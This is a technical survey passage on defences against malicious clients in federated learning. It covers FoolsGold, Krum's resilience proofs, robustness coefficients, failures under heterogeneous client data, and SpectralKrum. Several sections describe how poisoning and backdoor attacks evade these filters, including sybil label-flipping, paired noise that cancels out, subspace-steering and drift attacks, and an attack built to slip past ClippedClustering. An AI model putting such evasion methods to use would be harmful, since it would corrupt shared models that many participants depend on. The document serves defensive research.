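Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for an attacker who joins under many false identities, known as sybils. Such an attacker can easily outnumber the honest clients, so a defence that relies on an honest majority fails. But the sybils all share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than the updates of honest clients with different data do.

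The server proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far, since random sampling can make two sybils look different in any single round.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these sums and notes each client's highest value, vᵢ.
3. If vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, it multiplies client i's similarity to client j by vᵢ/vⱼ. This "pardoning" protects an honest client that happens to resemble the sybils, because the sybils resemble each other even more.
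4. It gives each client a weight of one minus its highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

FoolsGold is formally a re-weighting method too, but its last step reduces the weights of very similar clients to about zero, which effectively discards them. For deep networks, it compares only the output layer.

In one test, ten honest clients each held examples of a single digit, and sybils labelled 1s as 7s. Multi-Krum failed once sybils exceeded 33% of clients, even though Fung and colleagues set its parameter f to the true number of attackers. FoolsGold still worked with nine sybils, and in another test with 990. It did worst against a single attacker, because there was no accomplice whose updates resembled the attacker's. Combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum at f = 1 stopped a lone attacker and five sybils acting at the same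 time.

Sybils can also disguise themselves by having one add random noise to its update and another subtract the same noise. The two updates then look different, but their sum doesn't change. This worked when FoolsGold compared all the parameters of a digit classifier, but failed when it compared only the most influential ones, fewer than a tenth of the total, because noise that does not weaken the attack has to go into parameters that have little influence.

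| Method | Number for each vector | Expected honest behaviour | What the server discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Squared distances to nearest neighbours | A dense group | All but one vector |
| Medoid | Sum of distances to all others | A majority around a centre | All but one vector |
| FLAME | Cosine distances to all others | Over half share a direction | Vectors outside the majority cluster |
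| GShield | Deviation from usual similarity | Similarity as in the safe rounds | Vectors over the limit |
| Divide-and-Conquer | Squared projection on the main direction | No extreme position along it | The highest scores |
| FLTrust | Cosine similarity to the server's update | Agreement with the server | Vectors at 90 degrees or more |
| FoolsGold | Highest cosine similarity to another client | Clients differ | Vectors that closely match another |

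### When Krum and FoolsGold disagree

Suppose seven clients train a model with six parameters, and f = 2. The five honest clients have completely different data, and each sends an update of length 1 that changes a different one of the first five parameters. Both malicious clients send (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

Any two different updates are perpendicular, with a squared distance of 2. Krum uses three neighbours here, so each honest client scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Each malicious client scores 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, because the other malicious client sent the same update, so Krum returns the malicious update. The cosine similarity is 1 between the malicious clients and 0 between all other pairs, so FoolsGold gives the malicious clients a weight of 0 and the honest clients a weight of 1.

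Now suppose the five honest clients have the same data and all send (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), while the malicious clients send (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Each honest client has a Krum score of 0, so Krum returns the honest update. FoolsGold gives every honest client a weight of 0 and averages only the malicious updates.

Each rule therefore fails where the other succeeds, and similarity alone doesn't show which case applies. In practice, honest updates are never quite identical, which helps FoolsGold. Fung and colleagues reported attack success below 1% even when all clients drew from the same mix of classes, since random batches kept the honest updates different enough from one another.

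Nguyen and colleagues got a much worse result for FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 with images assigned to clients at random. The backdoor worked 100% of the time, and main-task accuracy fell to 52.3%. On the Reddit data, where each client is a different user, FoolsGold stopped the same attack completely. Differences between the attacks probably explain part of the disagreement, because Fung and colleagues' sybils mostly trained on relabelled data without trying to imitate honest clients, while Nguyen and colleagues' sybils deliberately stayed close to the honest clients.

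The FeRA defence uses similarity as one of several warning signs. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, argue that a backdoor has to work reliably over hundreds of rounds, which makes the models that carry it unusually consistent. One of FeRA's two filters flags a client only if its model is highly similar to others, its internal representations vary little, and it has a low score for directional alignment. Honest clients whose models are merely similar should therefore be safer than under FoolsGold, but the server needs 64 examples of its own to measure the representations.

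## What has been proved about Krum, and under which assumptions

According to Bareilles and colleagues, Krum was the first aggregation rule with a resilience guarantee. The original proof, by Blanchard and colleagues, shows that Krum's output points roughly along the true gradient if all honest vectors come from one distribution and their noise is small compared with the gradient. Later proofs drop both conditions and limit Krum's error to a multiple of the variance among honest vectors. That limit holds for any data, but it allows large errors when the honest vectors differ widely.

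### Resilience as an angle

Write g for the true gradient, G for the random vector that an honest client sends, and E for the average over the clients' random choice of training examples. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest vectors are independent draws of G, with E[G] = g. They call an aggregation rule F (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever the f malicious clients send, even if they choose their vectors after seeing the honest ones:

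1. E[F] · g ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of terms such as E‖G‖ʳ or E‖G‖ × E‖G‖ʳ⁻¹, in which the exponents add up to r.

The first condition concerns the direction of the average output. With α = 30 degrees, sin α is 0.5, so the average output's component along the gradient must be at least half the gradient's length. The output of a single round may still point the wrong way. The second condition rules out attacks that leave the average output unchanged but occasionally make an individual output very large.

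The first condition holds if Krum's average output E[F] lies within some distance R of the true gradient g, where R is less than ‖g‖. Then E[F] · g is at least ‖g‖² − R‖g‖, and sin α = R/‖g‖.

### Why a malicious winner must be close to honest vectors

If Krum selects an honest vector, the distance is fairly easy to control. The hard case is a malicious winner, B, because its distribution can be anything. But B can win only if its Krum score is no higher than that of any honest vector Vᵢ:

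(sum of B's squared distances to its neighbours) ≤ (sum of Vᵢ's squared distances to its neighbours)

Some of B's neighbours on the left side may be accomplices. Dropping their terms cannot increase the left side, so the inequality still holds for B's honest neighbours alone, of which there are at least n − 2f − 2.

On the right-hand side, some of Vᵢ's neighbours may be malicious too. But Vᵢ has n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 other clients. At most f clients are malicious, so at least one of these f + 1 is honest, and its vector is at least as far from Vᵢ as any neighbour is. The proof therefore replaces each distance to a malicious neighbour with the distance to this honest client's vector.

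The right side now contains only distances between honest vectors, which the attackers can't change. B can be far from its honest neighbours only if honest vectors are far from each other. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the median of more than 2f numbers, which always lies between two honest values or equals one.

To turn this into a number, let dσ² be the average squared distance of an honest vector from g, so that √d·σ is the typical length of the honest noise. Two independent honest vectors are then 2dσ² apart on average, in squared distance. The average squared distance between B and the mean of its honest neighbours comes out as at most

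[(n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) × 2dσ²

For 20 clients with four malicious, the figure is 14.8dσ² for a malicious winner and 2dσ² for an honest one. The proof doesn't establish how likely each client is to win, so it adds up the figures for all of them, which gives (16 × 2 + 4 × 14.8)dσ² = 91.2dσ². Only one client wins in any round, so this sum makes the final constant much larger than it needs to be.

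The proof uses the assumption that honest vectors are independent and identically distributed in three places. It takes the mean of every honest vector to be g, uses 2dσ² as the expected squared distance between every honest pair, and replaces averages of products with products of averages to obtain the second condition. When clients hold different data, two honest clients can have different average gradients gᵢ and gⱼ. If their samples are equally noisy, the expected squared distance between their vectors is then 2dσ² + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² rather than 2dσ².

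Even with identical data, the written proof has a gap. Its first line replaces g with the average of the winner's honest neighbours, as though that average also had mean g. But these neighbours are selected for being close to the winner, which can bias their average. Suppose there are three honest clients and no attackers, and each client sends 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Krum uses one neighbour here, so it returns whichever value at least two clients sent, and the winner's neighbour always has the same value as the winner. The proof's first line would therefore imply that Krum's output has the true mean, 0.1. But Krum returns 1 only 2.8% of the time, so its mean is 0.028. The final result still holds, because the later analysis described below proves it in a different way.

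### How small the noise has to be

The result is that Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

This η is a constant that depends on n and f, not the step size η in the training formula. The angle α satisfies sin α = η(n, f) · √d · σ / ‖g‖, so less noise means a smaller angle.

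With n = 20 and f = 4, η is √91.2, or about 9.55, so the typical length of the honest clients' noise must stay below about 10.5% of the gradient's length.

| n | f | η(n, f) | Largest noise, as a share of the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.3 | 15.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 9.55 | 10.5% |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 36.1 | 2.8% |

In the last row, the limit is almost four times stricter than with 20 clients, even though the malicious share is still a fifth. This is odd, because more clients ought to make the honest group easier to find. For a fixed malicious share, η grows in proportion to n. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor was possible.

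If the noise in a gradient computed from one example is as long as the true gradient, 20 clients, four of them malicious, need batches of at least 92 examples to meet the condition. Once the true gradient shrinks to a tenth of that length and the noise stays the same, they need batches of more than 9,120 examples.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) checks the condition in real training. It estimates the ratio of noise to gradient over the first 100 steps at several batch sizes, and compares it with the limits for Multi-Krum and for a rule that averages the subset of vectors with the smallest diameter. Where the ratio is above the limit, an attacker may be able to break the guarantee. The ratio is probably lower in these steps than later, because gradients tend to be longer early in training.

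*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that the condition is sufficient for Krum's resilience but may not be necessary. At the time, the condition was the only theoretical test for this kind of resilience. Guerraoui and colleagues note that checking the definition of resilience directly is nearly impossible because it depends on what malicious clients send. In the 2017 experiments with batches of three examples, Krum succeeded even though the condition was probably not met. With 20 clients and six attackers, the condition would have required noise below 7% of the gradient's length.

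### What happens near a minimum

Blanchard and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. The error function must be smooth and non-negative, and the step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Far from the origin, the gradient must point roughly away from it, so that gradient descent moves back toward it. The noise condition must hold at every point with one fixed angle α, and there are some limits on how fast the noise can grow.

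The noise condition is hard to meet at a minimum, where training is supposed to end. The gradient is zero there, so the condition can hold only if the noise is zero too. With sampled gradients, every training example must then have a zero gradient at the same point, as when a model fits all its training data perfectly. Guerraoui and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule can satisfy the condition if honest clients add random noise to protect their privacy, because that noise doesn't shrink with the gradient.

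Blanchard and colleagues knew this and interpreted the theorem more weakly, as a guarantee that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η(n, f) · √d · σ. They call the error there "almost flat". Krum's average step goes downhill outside this region, but inside it malicious clients can exploit the noise to steer the result.

What counts as "flat" therefore depends on the noise. For a model with one parameter x and error x²/2, the gradient is x. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then with 20 clients, four of them malicious, the flat region runs from −9.55 to 9.55, and the error at its edge is 45.6. Batches of 100 examples would cut the noise to 0.1, the region to ±0.955 and the error at its edge to 0.456. If training starts inside the region, the theorem provides no protection. A small gradient can also occur on a plateau or at a saddle point, where the error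 falls in some directions and rises in others, so reaching the region doesn't mean that the model is nearly as good as it could be.

Guerraoui and colleagues later made this reading precise by requiring the noise condition only where the gradient is longer than some threshold τ. The smallest expected squared gradient length over T rounds is then at most the larger of τ² and a term that shrinks roughly as log T/√T. This bound covers only the best round, so the final model could have a larger gradient.

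### A bound relative to the honest variance

The later analysis separates aggregation from training. It takes any n vectors and asks how far a rule's output can be from the honest mean, compared with how far the honest vectors themselves are from it. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

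‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · Var

where x̄ is the mean of the vectors in S and Var is their average squared distance from x̄. The inequality has to hold for every possible S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better.

This definition involves no randomness, and it doesn't require the honest vectors to share a distribution or be gradients. It therefore also applies to FedAvg updates, though the convergence theorems built on it still assume gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gave an earlier definition that also assumes nothing about how the vectors are distributed. The earlier definition compares the error with the largest distance between two honest vectors, which is a looser standard than the variance.

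For Krum, Allouah and colleagues proved

κ = 6 (1 + f/(n − 2f))

which is 8 for n = 20 and f = 4. Krum's output can then be at most √8, or about 2.8, times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest vector is. The proof is for Krum\*, and it counts each vector among its own n − f nearest.

The proof is short:

1. An honest client's score uses its n − f nearest vectors, so it can't exceed the sum of its squared distances to the n − f honest ones. Averaged over the honest clients, that sum is 2(n − f) · Var. The winner has the lowest score of all, so its score is at most this average.
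2. The winner's n − f nearest vectors and the n − f honest vectors must have at least n − 2f vectors in common, because there are only n vectors altogether.
3. For each vector xᵢ in this overlap, ‖F − x̄‖² ≤ 2‖F − xᵢ‖² + 2‖xᵢ − x̄‖². Adding these up gives (n − 2f)‖F − x̄‖² ≤ 4(n − f) · Var + 2(n − f) · Var. Dividing by n − 2f gives κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is the formula above.

Like the 2017 proof, the new proof uses the fact that Krum selects a malicious vector only if it scores at least as low as the honest vectors, whose scores depend on the distances between them. But the new proof compares Krum's output with the mean of the vectors that honest clients sent, so it requires no assumptions about how those vectors were generated.

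The bound also carries over to Krum as first defined. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds the coefficient for a server that assumes a number of malicious clients other than the true number, f. The original Krum, which uses n − f − 2 neighbours, is the same as Krum\* run by a server that assumes f + 1 malicious clients. The bound then becomes 6(n − f)/(n − 2f − 1), or about 8.7 for 20 clients of which four are malicious. Krum\* requires the assumed number to be below n/2. For f + 1 this means 2f + 2 < n, which is the condition that Blanchard and colleagues set.

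If honest clients have identical data, the new bound also improves on the old one. The mean of all the honest vectors has expected value g, because it involves no selection, so Krum's average output lies within √κ · √d · σ of g. The factor falls from 9.55 to about 2.95, and the noise can be up to 34% of the gradient's length instead of 10.5%. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, the limit on noise rises from 2.8% to 35%. This fills the gap in the 2017 proof. It also resolves the question about a smaller factor, because κ hardly changes with n when the malicious share is fixed.

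### How Krum compares with the best possible rule

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 for 20 clients with four malicious. Suppose 16 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, their variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest clients could also be the four that sent 1 and 12 of those that sent 0, in which case their mean is 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875. The rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 again, and its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance.

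Krum's proven coefficient of 8 is 24 times this minimum. Bareilles and colleagues (2026) lowered the upper bound for Krum\* to (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f), or 7.77 in this case, and proved that the true value is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) when n is even, or 1.29 here. They describe the earlier analysis as loose where it had been thought tight. However, the factor in the upper bound fell only from 6 to 5.83, and Allouah and colleagues claimed in their appendix that the analysis was tight only in order of magnitude.

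The following table gives the proven ranges for two cases. Multi-Krum here uses the scores of Krum\* and m = n − f.

| Rule | κ for n = 20, f = 4 | κ for n = 100, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum\* | 1.29 to 7.77 | 0.98 to 5.89 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.33 to 4.43 | 0.04 to 1.33 |
| Geometric median | at most 7.11 | at most 4.08 |
| Coordinate-wise median | at most 7.11 | at most 4.08 |
| Trimmed mean | at most 2.67 | at most 0.06 |
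| Any rule | at least 0.33 | at least 0.01 |

When attackers are rare, the best possible coefficient is close to zero. The trimmed mean gets near it, but Krum doesn't, because it returns a single client's vector. If half the honest clients send 1 and half send −1, their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, but Krum has to return 1 or −1, so its squared error is as large as the variance, however few attackers there are. The main proposal of Allouah and colleagues is to average each vector with its nearest neighbours before running Krum, which brings the coefficient down to the best possible order.

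Multi-Krum's upper bound is lower than Krum's, which fits its better record in practice. But the two rules' ranges overlap in both columns, so the proofs don't show that Multi-Krum is more robust. The coefficients also describe the worst case over all possible inputs, so a rule with a smaller coefficient may still do worse against a particular attack.

### When the honest variance is large

A bound relative to the variance of the honest vectors needs no assumption about the data, because the error it allows grows with the spread of those vectors. If every honest vector moves 100 times further from the mean, κ stays at 8 and the allowed error becomes 100 times larger.

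The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues shows what this costs in training. Let Δ² be an upper limit, over all possible models, on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean, where each client computes its gradient on all of its data. After T rounds, the squared length of the gradient at the model the server returns is at most

4κΔ² + (a term that shrinks as 1/T)

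If the clients have identical data, Δ is zero and the gradient goes to zero despite the attackers. Otherwise, the first term remains however long training lasts. For κ = 8 it is 32Δ², which allows a gradient about 5.7 times as long as Δ. If Δ is more than 18% of the gradient's length at the start, the untrained model already satisfies the limit. No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient length below the order of (f/n)Δ², so some error is unavoidable when the clients' data differ.

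A second theorem covers clients that send a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum. The permanent term becomes 36κΔ², and the contribution of sampling noise fades as training goes on, so the noise no longer has to be small compared with the gradient. This guarantee holds on average over the random sampling. It removes much of the earlier difficulty near a minimum, but only for noise that averages out over rounds, and differences between clients' datasets do not average out.

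The distance between Krum's output and the honest mean is at most √κ times the honest spread, so the output is sure to point less than 90 degrees away from that mean only if the spread is below about a third of the mean's length. With a larger spread, Krum can satisfy its bound and still move the model in a direction that increases the loss. Suppose 16 honest clients train a model with one parameter, and because their data differs, eight send 1.5 and eight send −0.5. Their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 1. Four malicious clients also send −0.5, which is now the most common value, so Krum returns it. The squared error is 1, far below the 8 that the guarantee allows, but the step is in the opposite direction to the honest mean.

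## What happens when honest clients hold different data

Krum's guarantees depend on the second premise, that honest vectors form one cluster. When clients hold different kinds of data, their vectors can form several clusters or none. Krum can then discard an honest minority, select from different clusters in different rounds, or select a malicious vector that lies between clusters.

### Why honest updates move apart

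At the start of training, a digit classifier might give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Its last layer has one bias per digit. With the usual cross-entropy error, the gradient for each bias is the predicted probability minus that digit's share of the client's data. A client with only 3s and 7s, in equal numbers, has a gradient of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for those two biases and 0.1 for the other eight. A client with only 1s and 4s, also in equal numbers, has −0.4 for its own two digits and 0.1 for the rest. Over these ten biases, the two gradients are about 104 degrees apart, so a small step against one client's gradient increases the other client's error.

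Taking several local steps can widen the gap between honest clients' updates. Suppose two clients start from (0, 0). Both clients' data favours a value of 1 for the first parameter, but for the second, one client's data favours 1 and the other's favours −1. Each step moves the first parameter half the remaining distance to its favoured value and the second parameter 5% of the distance. After one step, the updates are (0.5, 0.05) and (0.5, −0.05), about 11 degrees apart. After 50 steps, they are roughly (1, 0.92) and (1, −0.92), about 85 degrees apart. The first parameter soon gets close to 1 for both clients, so later steps almost entirely change the second, which moves in opposite directions. Dang and colleagues call this client drift.

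If clients have the same kind of data, extra local steps make their updates more similar, because each update averages out the noise of many batches. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, measured the cosine similarity between honest clients' updates. With FedSGD, the similarities varied widely whether or not the data was IID, and many were negative. With FedAvg and 50 local steps, the updates pointed in almost the same direction on IID data but were less similar on non-IID data. So FedAvg can make filtering easier or harder, depending on the data.

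*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) associates uneven classes, very small local datasets and differences between users with greater disagreement between clients. Many classes or high-dimensional inputs mostly make each client's own gradient noisier.

### An honest minority is discarded

Suppose seven honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, −1.9 and −2.1. The server sets f = 2 as a precaution, so each Krum score uses three neighbours. The client that sent 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.09. The client that sent −1.9 has only one close neighbour, so it scores 0.04 + 7.29 + 8.41 = 15.74, and the client that sent −2.1 scores 18.06. Krum therefore returns 1.0, although the mean of all seven numbers is 0.23. Multi-Krum with m = 5 also leaves out both clients near −2 and returns 1.12, the mean of the five positive numbers.

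This exclusion can last throughout training. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and each client sends the difference between the value that best fits its data and the current value. The gaps between clients' updates stay the same as the parameter changes, so Krum selects the same client in every round and the parameter settles at 1.0, compared with 0.23 under averaging. If each client's error is half the squared distance between the parameter and its best value, using Krum instead of averaging cuts the average error of the five majority clients from 0.42 to 0.03 but raises the average error of the other two from 2.49 to 4.5.

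If the two clients near −2 were attackers, Krum's answer would be right. The server receives the same seven numbers whether those clients are attackers or honest, so it can't tell which they are. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) attribute the unavoidable training error described earlier to the difficulty of telling whether an unusual update is an attack or comes from a client with valuable specialised data.

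There is an exception when one model can fit every honest client's data. All honest gradients then shrink to zero near that model, and attackers become easier to spot as training goes on. A theorem for this case shows that training can reach the optimum if the differences between clients shrink fast enough along with the gradient, and if the aggregation rule returns the exact honest mean when there are no attackers. Krum on its own doesn't return that mean.

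An experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues shows that excluding a minority of clients can keep a model from learning the less common classes. They trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on a dataset in which each successive digit had only a fraction of the previous digit's examples. With IID data, Krum reached 98.0% accuracy. With non-IID data, it reached 89.9%, while averaging reached 98.8%. Accuracy below 90% on this dataset corresponded to learning only the two or three most common digits.

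### Selection jumps between groups

When some honest clients send 1 and the others send −1, Krum has to return one of those two values. If the same clients take part in every round and always send the same values, Krum always returns the larger group's value. If the server samples different clients each round, the larger group can change, and so can the value Krum returns.

Suppose 70% of a large population would send 1 and the rest −1, and the server samples ten clients per round with f = 3. Krum scores each client using its five nearest neighbours, so if at least six clients send the same value, they all score zero and Krum selects one of them. It selects a minority client in about 10% of rounds, if ties are split evenly, and the model then takes a full step in the minority's direction. Averaging the ten vectors would give about 0.4 in a typical round, whereas Krum always returns 1 or −1.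 Over many rounds, Krum's output averages about 0.8, twice the population mean, because it selects the minority in only about 10% of rounds although they make up 30% of the population.

There is less direct evidence that Krum jumps between groups of honest clients than that it excludes some of them. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, warn that Krum may oscillate between such groups, and they report unstable or persistently low accuracy for it under one attack, but an accuracy curve cannot show which clients Krum selected. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured each client's influence in a federation of six regions with breast cancer data. In this test, Krum mostly stayed with the smallest region, Canada, which it selected in about 73% of rounds, or 4.4 times its equal share. It never selected the region called South.

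### A malicious vector between honest groups

Suppose five honest clients send −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and two malicious clients both send −2. Again f = 2, so each score uses three neighbours.

| Value sent | Three nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2, −2, −1 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 6 |
| −1 | −2, −2, −3 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 6 |
| 1 | −1, 3, −2 | 4 + 4 + 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 1, 5, −1 | 4 + 4 + 16 | 24 |
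| 5 | 3, 1, −1 | 4 + 16 + 36 | 56 |
| −2 (malicious, sent twice) | −2, −3, −1 | 0 + 1 + 1 | **2** |

Krum returns −2, although the honest mean is 1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The attackers can make Krum return any value from −3 to 5 in the same way. Each attacker sends the same value as another attacker, so two fairly close honest neighbours are enough for Krum to select it.

Krum also selects a malicious value with the tightly grouped honest values used earlier, which range from 0.8 to 1.5. Two attackers at 0.9 each score 0.02, lower than the best honest client's 0.03, so Krum returns 0.9 instead of the honest mean of 1.12. The error of 0.22 is small only because the honest values are close together.

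With more than one parameter, a vector between two groups can also move the model in a direction that no honest client's vector does. Suppose eight honest clients send (1, 0), eight send (−1, 0), and four malicious clients send (0, 0.8). With f = 4, each score uses 14 neighbours. A malicious client scores about 18.0 and an honest client 18.6, so Krum returns (0, 0.8) and changes the second parameter, which no honest client changed. If all 16 honest clients had sent (0, 0), they would have scored zero and Krum would have returned (0, 0).

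In high dimensions, honest updates may be nearly perpendicular to one another. If they all have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, any two have a squared distance of 2, but each has a squared distance of only 1 from the zero vector. A single malicious client can then get Krum to select its update by sending all zeros, and if this happens in every round, the model never changes.

Li and colleagues tested an attack that uses similarly short vectors. Malicious clients send the mean of the honest clients' vectors, reversed and halved in length. With FedSGD on non-IID digit images, this reduced Krum's accuracy from 78.6% to 52.3%, while plain averaging's accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 95.4%. With IID data, Krum's accuracy fell less, from 96.0% to 88.6%.

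### Rules that fail with no attacker

Li and colleagues also compared eight robust rules without attackers. They divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. For the non-IID runs they used a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, which left each client with no examples of some classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for plain averaging and six of the rules, where random guessing would get 10%.

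| Rule | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedAvg, IID | FedAvg, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.4 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 63.4 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 10.0 | 72.0 | 27.1 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 | 17.1 | 72.9 | 28.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8 | 10.0 | 80.7 | 57.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 63.0 |
| Clustering | 81.8 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 61.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 81.6 | 76.8 | 79.7 | 62.5 |

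With FedSGD on non-IID data, Krum did no better than guessing, while plain averaging reached 81.2%. Krum's low score in the last column is partly due to FedAvg's own trouble with uneven data, but Krum still scored 36 points below averaging there. Li and colleagues suggest that Krum and the geometric-median rules tend to return something close to a single update, which represents the clients poorly when their data differs.

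The trimmed mean's good results are less impressive than they look. On the digit images, its accuracy without attackers matched that of plain averaging to two decimal places in all four settings, which suggests that the experimenters had set the number of malicious clients to zero, so nothing was trimmed. If they did the same for Krum, each score used 18 of the 19 other clients, and Krum selected a vector close to the plain average. That vector still came from a single client whose data lacked some of the classes.

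Clustering, a two-group rule of the kind that FLAME avoids, splits the clients by cosine distance and averages the larger group. ClippedClustering, which Li and colleagues proposed, first shortens any update longer than the median length of all updates so far. Both rules still average many vectors, and without attackers they trailed plain averaging by less than five points in every column.

Attacks on ClippedClustering are also more effective when clients have different data. When a quarter of the clients added random noise, ClippedClustering's accuracy with FedSGD was 73.9% on IID data and 20.3% on non-IID data. Li and colleagues designed an attack against this defence. The attackers compute the average cosine similarity δ between the two honest clusters. They send vectors that point as far as possible from the honest mean while keeping a similarity of just over δ to the larger cluster,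 so that the server groups them with that cluster.

The more the honest clusters differ, the smaller δ is and the more freedom the attackers have. Their vectors can be up to 26 degrees from the centre of the larger cluster if δ is 0.9, and up to 84 degrees if δ is 0.1. With FedSGD and 15% malicious clients, ClippedClustering lost little performance on IID data, but training diverged on non-IID data. Divergence didn't always reduce accuracy. In one test on digit images, the model's error reached the maximum that Li and colleagues plotted, but the model still classified 92% of images correctly.

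### SpectralKrum

Tripathi and colleagues tried to make honest updates cluster again by comparing them along only a few directions. Their idea is that honest clients differ in many ways, but that the combined updates move the model mostly within a small subspace. If the server compares clients only within that subspace, honest updates should be closer together. SpectralKrum works as follows in each round:

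1. The server takes the last 50 combined updates and centres them. It discards the tenth with the greatest length and the tenth with the smallest, and finds the main directions along which the rest vary. These directions form the columns of a matrix U.
2. It projects each client's update uᵢ onto them, giving zᵢ = Uᵀuᵢ.
3. It computes Krum scores from the shorter vectors zᵢ and keeps the n − f − 2 clients with the lowest scores.
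4. For each of these clients, it measures how much of the original update lies outside the subspace, ρᵢ = ‖uᵢ − UUᵀuᵢ‖. It rejects the client if ρᵢ is above the 98th percentile of the same measure for the stored updates. If this would reject everyone, it keeps the client with the smallest ρᵢ.
5. It averages the remaining original updates, applies the result and stores it for later rounds.

SpectralKrum is therefore closer to Multi-Krum than to Krum, because it usually averages several clients.

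Tripathi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them sampled per round, and a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1. The model was a small convolutional network with about 10,000 parameters. The main results are for two attackers. The following table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rounds rather than measured at the end. In the label-flip attack, malicious clients train on wrong labels. In adaptive steering, they estimate the subspace and hide most of the harmful change inside it. In buffer drift, they add a small, slowly growing shift that contaminates the stored updates.

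| Rule | No attack | Label flip | Adaptive steering | Buffer drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 47.5 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.7 | 47.5 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 39.6 | 54.7 |

Krum's accuracy was between 26% and 28% in every test, with or without attackers, so attacks can't explain why it was so low. Multi-Krum uses the same kind of score to choose vectors but averages several of them, and it was almost twice as accurate. Most of Krum's lost accuracy here therefore seems to come from returning only one client's vector.

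SpectralKrum did much better than Krum but never clearly better than Multi-Krum, which it beat only under buffer drift, by 0.05 points. Tripathi and colleagues write that it matches or exceeds Multi-Krum under both subspace attacks, but in their results it was slightly behind under adaptive steering. It took about 1.3 seconds of computation per round, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum.

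Under label flipping, SpectralKrum was 11 points behind Multi-Krum. Tripathi and colleagues explain that training on wrong labels produces updates that stay within the honest subspace, so step 4 cannot detect them. This doesn't explain the seven-point gap with no attack. The limit in step 4 may be too strict, because the server derives it from the same combined updates it used to find the subspace, and a single client's update reflects more of the peculiarities of that client's data. Step 4 could then reject honest clients, bringing back the problem the projection was supposed to solve.

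The published settings are also inconsistent. They specify 50 directions, but only 40 stored updates remain after trimming, and 40 vectors can't span 50 directions. The paper says the server uses the coordinate-wise median in such a case, but SpectralKrum's results differ from the median's, so the code presumably uses fewer directions.

### Who bears the cost

When a filter excludes a client with unusual data, that client still receives the global model, but the model has not learned from its data. Malkani measured the effect on real hospital data, with no attackers but with the server configured to defend against one. On skin-lesion images from six centres, plain averaging reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 49.6%, while Krum reached 23.2%. Krum never selected the model from the centre that held 53.4% of the training images. On breast cancer data,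 where the score measures how well the model ranks patients by survival, Krum scored 69.0 and plain averaging scored 82.0.

On the skin images, Multi-Krum was only 1.6 points less accurate overall than averaging. But accuracy at the worst-served centre fell from 43.8% to 36.8%, and one centre with 9.7% of the training images had no influence on the global model. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss these problems.

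In this test, Multi-Krum kept five of the six centres, so without an attacker it rejected an honest one in every round. It was on average 2.0 points more accurate when the largest centre attacked than when that centre did not take part. With the attacker present, Multi-Krum could reject it and keep all five honest centres, but with only those five taking part, it still had to reject one.

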